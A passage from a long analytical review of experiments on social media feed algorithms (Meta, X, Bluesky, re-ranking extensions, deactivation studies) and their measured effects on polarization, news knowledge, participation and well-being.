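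The original researchers replied that their results had always been a comparison with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their conclusions stood. They had written in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta told the editor of *Science* it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner said that the company had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of research done with platforms, objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures. The objection is fair, because readers could not tell from a general caution about other ranking systems that this one had changed partway through the study.

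The dispute weakens the finding on polarization less, since Bagchi and colleagues did not study attitudes, but it still weakens it somewhat. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the two feeds would have been more alike than usual, and switching between them would have been less likely to change anyone's attitudes. The project's other experiments can't settle this, because they took place in the same months. The experiment therefore shows only that, in the autumn of 2020, moving people to a chronological feed did not make them less polarized than people whose ranked feed was subject to emergency measures.

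Rizoiu makes the same objection to the newest study in the project and adds that the feed it tested no longer exists. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so it could no longer identify untrustworthy sources there in the same way.

### Switching ranking on at X

Facebook's users already had a ranked feed, so the Meta researchers could only test removing it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing one in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked For You tab, which included strangers' posts, and a chronological Following tab. Without X's help, the researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on a randomly chosen tab for about seven weeks.

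Of the 4,965 people who finished the experiment, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed, which was the default, and 1,206 on the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to stay on the same one. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched ranking on became more engaged with X and gave more conservative answers on several issues. They put more weight on issues that Republicans tend to consider important, such as immigration, crime and inflation. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and less likely to think well of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations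 further to the right than those who stayed on the chronological feed (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If scores followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the exact middle past about 5 in every 100 people.

Switching ranking off had no comparable effect. The estimate on the same index was 0.017, slightly to the right and not statistically significant. Three times as many people began on the ranked feed, so a shift to the left as large as the other group's shift to the right would have been easy to detect.

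The averages before any statistical adjustment show the pattern:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

People who stayed on the chronological feed differed from the other three groups, which were similar to one another. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed roughly matched its regular users, and regular users who had switched to the chronological feed had not changed.

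Neither switching the ranked feed on nor switching it off changed people's party or their affective polarization. For those who switched it on, the estimated effect on an index combining the two was −0.004 standard deviations, or almost zero. The change in policy views came mostly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small for a firm comparison between the groups.

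The researchers also collected the first hundred posts that some participants would see under each setting. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also had 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. Entertainment's share of the feed increased more than that of politics.

### Why switching off might not undo it

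Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. For example, a user who turns it on might see a conservative activist's posts, like them and follow him. If she later turns ranking off, she still follows him, so his posts keep appearing in her chronological feed.

The data fit this explanation. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched ranking on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts at the end. If they had gone back to the chronological tab, they would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Among people who began on the ranked feed, switching it off made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts they followed.

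This matters for how one reads the Meta studies. An experiment that switches ranking off compares two groups who have both had years of it:

effect of switching off = Y(ranked before, chronological now) − Y(ranked before, ranked now)

Y is an attitude, such as the thermometer gap. The effect of having had ranking at all is a different quantity:

effect of ranking = Y(ranked before, ranked now) − Y(chronological before, chronological now)

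Switching ranking on and switching it off have equal and opposite effects only if past ranking leaves no trace. Suppose a group of users would have had a thermometer gap of 50 points without ranking, and years of ranking have raised it to 60. If researchers switch ranking off but the users keep the same accounts and the same grudges, the gap may stay at 60. The experiment would then find no effect, even though ranking had added 10 points. Nyhan and colleagues raised the same possibility about their own study. For ethical reasons, they had reduced like-minded posts rather than increased them, and they warned that an increase might have polarized people more than the reduction depolarized them. They found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. But nearly everyone had been there for more than seven weeks, so if that is long enough to leave a trace, this finding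 is only weak evidence against one.

However, the argument shows only that ranking could have had an effect, and in the X experiment neither switching ranking on nor switching it off changed affective polarization. The asymmetry was in opinions about policy and the news. It may explain why the Meta studies found no change in opinions of that kind, but it is a poor explanation for their finding on partisan hostility. A critic's better reply is that seven weeks may be too short. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties and feelings are harder to shift than views on current events, but they also point out that Piccardi and colleagues did change affective polarization by re-ranking X's feed themselves.

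### How far to trust the explanation

The effect found in the experiment comes from the 24% of participants who began on the chronological feed, which they had chosen. They were a little older, more often white, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other on such traits, and the groups' results still differed, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. People who choose to avoid a ranked feed may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when they lose it. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison among these people, but does not guarantee that the default users reacted the same way when they first encountered the ranked feed.

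Many of the 1,206 people in the chronological group had probably used a ranked feed before. Twitter introduced one in 2016, brought back the chronological feed in 2018 and pushed its recommended feed again in January 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. If the ranked feed's effects persist as the explanation requires, these people should already have been following the accounts it promoted. The explanation could still hold if the ranking promoted different accounts after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. The effects might also fade after a few years away from the ranked feed, but then they would be less persistent than Gauthier and colleagues suggest.

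The evidence on which accounts people follow is weaker than the evidence on opinions. Only 2,387 participants shared their account names, 556 of them from the group that began on the chronological feed. No participant switched ranking on and then off again, so the researchers infer that the effect would outlast the ranked feed from the behaviour of a different group, long-time users who switched it off. They also did not assign people to follow activists, so the new accounts may have changed people's opinions, or people whose opinions were already changing may have sought out new accounts. An experiment that moved chronological users to the ranked feed for two months and back for another two would resolve much of this uncertainty.

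Gauthier and colleagues' figures describe X in the summer of 2023, about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and the platform has since changed. Grok, the company's AI system, now sorts the Following tab by predicted engagement and relevance unless the user chooses chronological order, according to Social Media Today. A user who switches from For You to Following today would therefore mostly be exchanging one engagement ranking for another. X has also kept adjusting what it promotes, and in July 2026 it began showing replies from people a user follows more prominently, according to *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026).

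These figures also cover only one platform in one country. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the rightward shift was a by-product of promoting whatever got the most engagement, which in that setting happened to be conservative. Huszár and colleagues' audit lends this some support, since ranking already favoured the main party of the right in most of the countries they studied in 2020, well before Musk took over. In a country where the most engaging activists were on the left, the same software might push opinion to the left. The experiment can't separate a by-product of engagement ranking from a deliberate choice by the owner, because it compares the feeds as X built them.

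### Whether a change of opinion is a harm

These results don't prove that X damaged public discourse, though people who dislike Trump may read them that way. A person who decides that crime matters more than she used to think has not become less informed, more hostile or less willing to take part. People change their minds in healthy discussions too. A measure of harm also shouldn't depend on which side gains, and many people's reactions would reverse if seven weeks on a ranked feed had made users more liberal by the same 0.12 standard deviations.

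A better objection is about power. If a company can move its users' opinions by adjusting software they can't inspect, it has political influence that nobody voted for, whichever way it pushes. This is a reason to want outside checks on X, but it isn't evidence that the quality of discussion got worse.

How the opinions changed matters more than their direction. A user who moved to the right after reading good reporting on the border is in a different position from one who moved because activists' slogans had replaced that reporting in her feed. Gauthier and colleagues' audit points towards the second possibility, and Hodler, one of the researchers, said in University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that he found it shocking. Of the study's findings, the 58% drop in posts from news organizations comes closest to a harm on the measures used here.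 But the researchers did not test participants' knowledge of current events, so it's unknown whether those who lost the news posts knew less as a result or read the same stories elsewhere.

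## Experiments that replace the ranking with a different one

Instead of switching from engagement ranking to chronological order, a company could keep ranking posts but push insults down, add news from reliable outlets, or favour posts that appeal to both parties. Several groups of researchers have built feeds like these and tested them on real users. Their experiments compare a platform's existing feed with one its owner could have built. Companies may find such a feed more attractive than newest-first order, which on Facebook reduced incivility but showed users more untrustworthy content.

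### Changing a feed without the company's help

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram needed Meta's cooperation, but researchers can reorder X's feed with only the user's consent by using a browser extension, a small program added to a web browser. When the user opens X, its servers send a ranked list of posts. The extension intercepts the list before it reaches the screen and sends the text to the researchers' server, where software scores each post. The server returns the list in a new order, and the page displays it as if it had come from X. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, compares the extension to an ad blocker.

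Scoring posts takes time, and people might react to a slow page rather than to what is on it. Researchers therefore add the same delay to the control group's feed.

The method has two main limits. It doesn't reach phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. It also can choose only from the few dozen posts the platform has just sent, plus any the researchers can find elsewhere, whereas the company could choose from everything on the platform.

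### Partisan animosity on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.

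The study lasted ten days. For the first three, feeds were unaltered and hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. The researchers then ran two experiments side by side for a week. In one, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that people would see them only after a lot of scrolling. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. Altogether, 1,256 people finished, and about three-quarters of them said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

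*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the feeling thermometer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more hostile posts ended up 2.5 degrees colder than their control group (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

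Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny or almost twice as large as the estimates. But luck is a less likely explanation because the two experiments had different participants and opposite effects, as one would expect if hostile posts were the cause. The figures cover only warmth towards the other party, because the final survey had no question about how people felt about their own.

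Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 would normally have been hostile. One experiment removed about 15 of these and the other added only about four, so it is a little puzzling that the effects were nearly equal in size. Perhaps each hostile post beyond the usual number has a larger effect, or perhaps posts chosen to suit the user's politics have an especially strong one. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ a good deal.

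In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello said the study by Piccardi and colleagues appeared to contradict the Meta experiments, which had found no effect on polarization. Walter Quattrociocchi, also quoted, thought the two could be reconciled, and his reading is more convincing. Earlier experiments mostly changed which side's posts people saw, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed how much animosity they saw. About 32% of the posts their participants viewed were also political, compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user in 2020, partly because the researchers had turned away people whose feeds were less than 5% political.

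The experiment didn't measure how long the effect lasts, since participants took the final survey the day after it ended. The findings on emotion also call for caution. In short surveys placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger, by about five points out of 100, and less sadness, but neither difference was significant in the final survey, when they looked back on the week.

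### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build whole feeds, so researchers there don't have to rearrange a company's selection. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For the eight weeks around the 2024 election, each used one of three feeds, assigned at random:

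- The engagement feed picked popular recent posts that resembled those the user had reacted to before.
- The chronological feed served as the control.
- The "diversified" feed lowered toxic posts and posts by anyone who had already posted more than five times that day, and raised constructive ones.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it compared with the chronological feed. The diversified feed had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed.

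In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady describes the diversified feed as limiting extreme users without making decisions about content. That is hard to reconcile with the study's supplement, which describes a penalty for toxic posts and a boost for constructive ones. A feed that penalizes toxic posts should contain fewer of them, so this result mainly confirms that the software worked. In the peer reviews that *Nature* published with the study, one referee made much the same point about the original plan, calling the measures of feed content "almost like a manipulation check", a test of whether researchers changed what they meant to change.

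The effects on participants are more informative. People who were shown the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and Kellogg Insight reports that they overestimated this animosity. This finding, which the audits of Twitter and X could not show, supports Van Bavel's argument about misleading impressions of public opinion.

The researchers also asked participants how appropriate they found toxic political posts and how appropriate they thought other users found them. According to Kellogg Insight, participants with the engagement feed underestimated other users' tolerance of these posts, which the researchers had not expected. A feed can therefore mislead people about other users' views without making toxic posts seem normal. Brady suggests that toxic posts often have arguments underneath them, and that readers who see people objecting conclude that the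 community disapproves. A remark by Brady in the Northwestern release implies the opposite result, but the release also calls the result unexpected, which fits Kellogg Insight's version.

Participants' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. According to a referee's summary of the results, people with the chronological feed reported that they felt less animosity themselves than people with the engagement feed did. If that is right, the choice of feed affected polarization itself as well as perceptions of it. But the researchers had listed this outcome as exploratory, and two referees had warned beforehand that the planned groups, of about 530 people each, were too small to detect effects of the usual size. Small studies that do find such effects often overestimate them.

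After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Brady told Kellogg Insight that boredom had not driven people away from the new feed. A company would want to know whether bored users would leave if they were free to, but the study wasn't a good test of that because it required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week.

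### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The team held a competition for new rankings, which produced three of the five they tested. They chose the other two, using software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund that part of the work.

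| Ranking | What it did | Fall in polarization, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Raise bridging posts | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Raise bridging posts, lower toxic ones | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | 0.042 |
| Challenge stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took an unexpected position | Not significant |
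| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add news | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | 0.044 |

The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including a control group that saw the platforms' usual ranking. On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

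The 1.5 degrees and the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found measure different things, although Stray and colleagues call them similar. Some of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

The overall result was significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes the team had planned to test. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, but this adds less support than five independent comparisons would. All five groups shared one control group, and an unusually polarized control group would make every ranking appear to reduce polarization. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues' separate experiment is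 more reassuring.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree reduction with the long-run trend. The thermometer gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the new rankings undid the equivalent of two and a half years of growth. That is about a sixteenth of the roughly 24-degree increase over the whole period. The gain probably doesn't build up year after year, because the researchers think six months was long enough for users to settle into the new feeds. The comparison also doesn't show that feeds caused any of the 24-degree increase.

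Other attempts to reduce partisan animosity, most of them single sessions, have had an average effect of 5.4 degrees, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. The review raised doubts about how long those effects last and how many people the methods could reach. A platform, by contrast, can leave a ranking switched on for everybody. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is also consistent with the null results at Meta, because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more.

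Compared with the control group, participants with the new rankings spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X counts against the argument that a healthier feed must lose a company its audience. It suggests that X was not getting as much of its users' time as it could, although the extension measured only desktop use, and X may have been aiming at something other than time.

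People with the new rankings spent more time on social media but reported worse recent experiences there, scoring 0.038 standard deviations lower on an index of four questions. Most of the drop came from the ranking that added news (−0.068) and the one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they point out that news is often upsetting and that both rankings replaced posts users may have valued. The ranking that added news also had the largest estimated effect on polarization.

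The study found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, a result the team had listed as secondary. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even among people whose feeds had extra news. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports an experiment in which rankings did make people's beliefs more accurate, so they may help in other settings.

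The participants were not typical, since they did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. Only 3,739 answered the final survey, but the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between feeds, which matters more for a fair comparison than how many people dropped out.

### When a calmer feed makes people feel worse

Three members of Stray's team also took part in a smaller experiment with a more troubling result. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick working paper, reports on 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For six weeks, an extension hid every post and comment above a set toxicity score from some of them. The software defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion.

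After this change, users' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Twelve weeks after the start, symptoms were still higher than in the control group.

To test whether hiding any posts would unsettle people, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random for one control group, and this had no effect on mental health. Losing toxic posts in particular seems to have mattered, most likely because it made people lonelier. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, more than twice as much as the main symptoms. The harm was also greater for people whose feeds had more posts from ordinary users rather than big accounts, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around topics. A cousin's rude post about the school board is unpleasant, but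 you also learn from it what your cousin is upset about. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear leaning came from the user's own side.

The estimate comes from 664 people, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger sample, including among people whose feeds moved toxic posts down. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because people who keep scrolling can still see a post that was moved down but not one that was hidden. The larger study also asked how often people felt cheerful or rested, rather than about clinical symptoms.

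The five measures of public discourse used here don't include anxiety or loneliness, so these don't change the verdict on whether a less toxic feed is better for discourse, but a company or regulator has to consider them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't conclude that moderation is futile, and they cite evidence that reducing hateful content online can prevent hate crimes. They suggest labeling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions.

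### Avoidable harm

These experiments make it possible to ask about avoidable harm, meaning harm that a platform does with its present feed and would not do with another feed its owner could reasonably have used:

avoidable harm = V(platform with the better feed) − V(platform with its present feed)

A platform can do avoidable harm even if society is better off with it than without it, and even if its present feed is no worse than a chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues showed that X could have made its users slightly warmer towards their opponents by ranking hostile posts lower. They did not show that X's ranking had made those users colder to begin with. They think it probably had, because political posts got more engagement than other posts, although hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Their experiment is enough to support the claim that X could have done better,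 but the claim that engagement ranking caused the harm needs the audits or Brady and colleagues' comparison with a chronological feed.

There is fairly good evidence that current feed rankings cause some avoidable affective polarization. Two experiments in the United States in 2024, with different participants and different rankings, found that changing the ranking produced a small improvement, with little change in how much people used the platforms. There is almost no evidence of avoidable harm to knowledge, as adding news to feeds did not improve it. Whether the alternative feeds are better overall depends on how one weighs a degree or two of added warmth toward the other party against somewhat worse user experiences and, if toxic posts disappear completely, perhaps more anxiety.

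The small changes in time spent suggest that platforms could avoid some of this harm without losing much revenue. However, a few seconds a day per person may matter to a company with billions of users, and nobody has tested these rankings on a phone app, where the company earns much of its money. The software also judged posts by their text, so the results may not carry over to TikTok, which is mostly video. In a commentary on Piccardi and colleagues' study, quoted by Beckwith, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn against assuming that findings from one platform apply to another.

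The experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people scattered among hundreds of millions, so they justify neither dismissing effects of this size nor multiplying them by the number of Facebook users to claim a national transformation.

If a whole platform changed its ranking, the effect could be larger, because users would have less reason to write hostile posts. Stray and colleagues expect this, and they add that less polarized users share less polarizing material. Brady and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt this second effect, at least over eight weeks, because their participants saw very different feeds and kept posting and sharing much as before. Their experiment didn't test whether changing users' incentives would reduce hostile posts, because it left those incentives almost unchanged.

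The effect could also be smaller. Users would learn what the new software promotes, and some would write posts that sound compassionate and curious while saying the same things about their opponents. Those who most enjoy fighting might leave for a rival platform and take their audience with them. An experiment on scattered individuals doesn't capture these reactions either.

Even without such reactions, a small average effect can matter in a large population. Suppose polarization follows a bell curve and everyone's score falls by 0.027 standard deviations. The share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would drop from about 2.28% to 2.13%, or by roughly 1,400 people per million. That might reduce threats against local officials, or it might have no effect on them, since the study found no change in support for partisan violence. A company could learn much more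 by giving whole cities or countries a different feed and comparing them with places that kept the old one.

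## Experiments that pay people to leave a platform

A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a time and compares them with similar users who stay. It measures what happens when one person leaves while everybody else keeps using the platform. Felton (2026) points out that critics of social media mostly object to its mass adoption, which these experiments don't test. The experiments also can't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because leaving removes much more than the recommendation feed. Someone who quits Facebook, for example, also loses its groups and event invitations.

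### How the experiments worked

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited American Facebook users before the November 2018 midterm elections. Each participant named the lowest payment they would accept to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly offered almost everyone either $102 or nothing. Among people who had asked for less than $102, they compared the 580 who got the offer with the 1,081 who did not. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the 39% of participants who valued Facebook more highly.

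In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger version, run as part of the 2020 Meta collaboration with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of the users $150 to leave for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to leave for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew that the study was about leaving, and comparing them measures the effect of five additional weeks away.

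On a typical day, 15–20% of the people who were supposed to stay off the platform logged in anyway. The researchers corrected for this by scaling up the differences between the groups. If leavers cut their use by 87% compared with the control group and scored 0.10 standard deviations lower on an outcome, the estimated effect of leaving completely would be 0.10 / 0.87, or about 0.115 standard deviations.

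Two other experiments were in Europe. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, offered half of 2,246 French users €80 to leave Facebook during the April 2022 presidential election. Fewer than 40% of those offered the money said they had stayed off Facebook entirely, although some may have misread the question. The researchers did not scale up their estimates to account for this, so the estimates probably understate the effect of leaving. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, paid Bosnians to leave Facebook for one week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide.

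The main effects of leaving Facebook, in standard deviations, were:

| Experiment | Time away | Knowledge of recent news | Polarization | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | 4 weeks | −0.12 | −0.06 (not significant) | +0.09 |
| Bosnia, 2019 | 1 week | −0.27 | +0.24 (ethnic) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| United States, 2020 | 5 extra weeks | −0.10 | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 |
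| France, 2022 | About 3 weeks | −0.07 | Near zero | +0.05 |

Polarization here means affective polarization, except in Bosnia, where it means colder attitudes towards other ethnic groups.

### Where the time went

People who leave a platform have to do something else with the time, so every estimate combines two changes:

effect of leaving = Y(no Facebook, plus whatever replaces it) − Y(Facebook)

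The effect these experiments measure depends on what people do instead of using the platform, even if the platform itself stays the same. Suppose a user learns three things about politics from Facebook each week. The experiment will show that Facebook made her less informed if she leaves and reads a newspaper that teaches her five, but better informed if she watches crime dramas and learns nothing.

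In 2018, leaving the platform freed about an hour a day. Participants reported spending more time than usual watching television alone, doing other things alone away from a screen, and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media. They did not replace the lost news with other sources, and their total time with the news fell by eight minutes a day, from an average of 52.

Phone records from 2020 suggest that people replaced much more of the lost time with other apps. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tracked the phones of consenting participants. Leaving Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day but total phone use by only nine. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, and nearly all of it went to other apps, including TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter.

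The phone records are more reliable than people's memories, but the two groups may also have behaved differently. The researchers had warned the 2018 participants that using a Facebook login for another app would reactivate their accounts, so some may have avoided those apps. In 2020, the pandemic also left people with fewer places to go.

The Instagram experiment compares Instagram with its rivals more than it tests life without social media. Participants in the control group spent about 126 minutes a day on social media apps, and leaving Instagram shifted about 20 of those minutes to other apps, several of which also have recommendation feeds. If ranked feeds do similar damage on every platform, the experiment would show almost no effect.

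Leaving Facebook made people feel slightly better in both American experiments and in France. The estimated effect of leaving Instagram was smaller, at 0.041 standard deviations, and was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Asking people to cut down seems less effective. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments, with more than 870 participants in total, in which researchers asked some young adults to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve, but most of them went over the limit.

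### True news and false news

In all four experiments, people who left Facebook knew slightly less about recent news. In 2018, the control group averaged 7.26 out of 10 on a quiz, and leaving lowered the score by 0.14, or about one extra wrong answer for every seven people. In 2020, people who left were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. The effect was a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree.

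In France, leavers knew less about politics but no less about sport and entertainment. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest that people who don't look for political news still get it on Facebook when friends post about it. The researchers also sent some leavers four messages to help them, including one with advice on finding reliable and varied news. These people knew more about politics halfway through, but by the end, like the other leavers, they knew less than the control group.

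*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports that encouraging Americans to follow particular social media creators, rather than to leave a platform, also made them more politically knowledgeable during the 2024 election campaign. But the researchers used paid quizzes to get participants to watch, which gave them a reason to be more attentive than ordinary viewers.

Facebook may also spread false beliefs. In the 2020 experiment, people who left the platform were slightly better at telling true stories from misinformation, by 0.042 standard deviations. They were less likely to believe, for example, that voters had cast millions of fraudulent ballots. This result was not statistically significant after adjusting for multiple outcomes, and neither the 2018 experiment nor the French one detected any effect on belief in false stories. So the evidence that Facebook informs its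 users is stronger than the evidence that it misleads them.

That doesn't settle which effect matters more. Someone who missed the news about Justice Barrett can catch up in a minute, but someone who thinks the election was stolen may act on that belief for years. The quizzes also mostly test whether people recognize headlines, which they can do without understanding the issues.

### Participation

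Leaving Facebook reduced political participation in 2020 by 0.167 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090. Allcott and colleagues counted six activities as participation, including attending protests and talking about politics with people one knows. Most of the drop came from posting about politics and signing petitions online. Some of the drop follows from the design, since people can't post on Facebook after leaving it.

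Voting did not change. The researchers used both state voting records and participants' own reports, and they could rule out an effect on turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. The 2018 experiment also found no detectable effect on turnout, but its estimates were much less precise.

So the evidence for mobilization mainly shows that people on Facebook and Instagram are more politically active online. This counts as participation under the definition used here, but its value depends on what people post. For example, a petition about a dangerous junction and an insult to the other party's voters both raise the participation score.

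Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Donald Trump in 2020, by the equivalent of about 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. The estimate narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance, and people's opinions of Trump hardly changed, which makes a real effect on their votes less likely. As with the rightward shift on X, a change in votes would be evidence of Facebook's influence but not of harm to public discourse.

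### Polarization among Americans

Allcott and colleagues report that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced an overall index of political polarization by 0.16 standard deviations. The index combines several measures, though people often cite the result as evidence that Facebook divides Americans. The largest change was in how often people saw news that helped them understand their own party's point of view better than the other's, which is a measure of what they read. Their policy views also moved closer together, by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarization fell by less, and the drop was not statistically significant.

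The researchers did not find the change in policy views again in 2020, and could rule out an effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations. They suggest that people hear about a presidential campaign through so many channels that leaving one makes little difference, or that the two surveys asked about different issues. The 2018 result may also have been partly due to chance, since the 2020 Facebook sample was more than ten times as large.

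Deactivation in 2020 reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.030 for Instagram. Allcott and colleagues describe these effects as close to zero, and neither was statistically significant after adjustment. But they are about the same size as the significant reduction of 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found when they re-ranked people's feeds, although the comparison is rough because the two indexes differ. It would therefore be inconsistent to treat the re-ranking result as proof that feeds divide people and the deactivation result as proof that Facebook doesn't. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the Facebook estimate is equivalent to about a year and a half of growth, though leaving for five weeks may have had no effect.

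If both estimates are right, re-ranking a feed reduces partisan hostility about as much as leaving Facebook does. Re-ranking would then be better for public discourse, because people who left Facebook lost some knowledge of the news and people with re-ranked feeds did not.

### Bosnia and Cyprus

Asimovic and colleagues found that Bosnians who left Facebook regarded other ethnic groups less favorably than those who stayed, by 0.24 standard deviations. They had expected the opposite, because earlier research had linked social media to echo chambers, incivility and hate speech.

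Almost all of the decline came from towns where most people belonged to one group, and leaving had no effect in ethnically mixed towns. Leavers said they had spent more time with friends and family. In a town that is nearly all Serb or nearly all Bosniak, that probably meant discussing the war with people from their own group, whereas on Facebook they might have come across a former classmate from another group. The researchers also read Facebook's most popular news pages from that week and found that most articles emphasized the divisions between groups.

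This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 353 people completed the study, and the researchers had not planned to compare towns. People asked to leave Facebook were also more likely to drop out of the study. Of those 263 people, 159 returned the final survey, compared with 194 of the 258 asked to stay. The result would look the same if the more tolerant people in the group asked to leave were the ones who dropped out.

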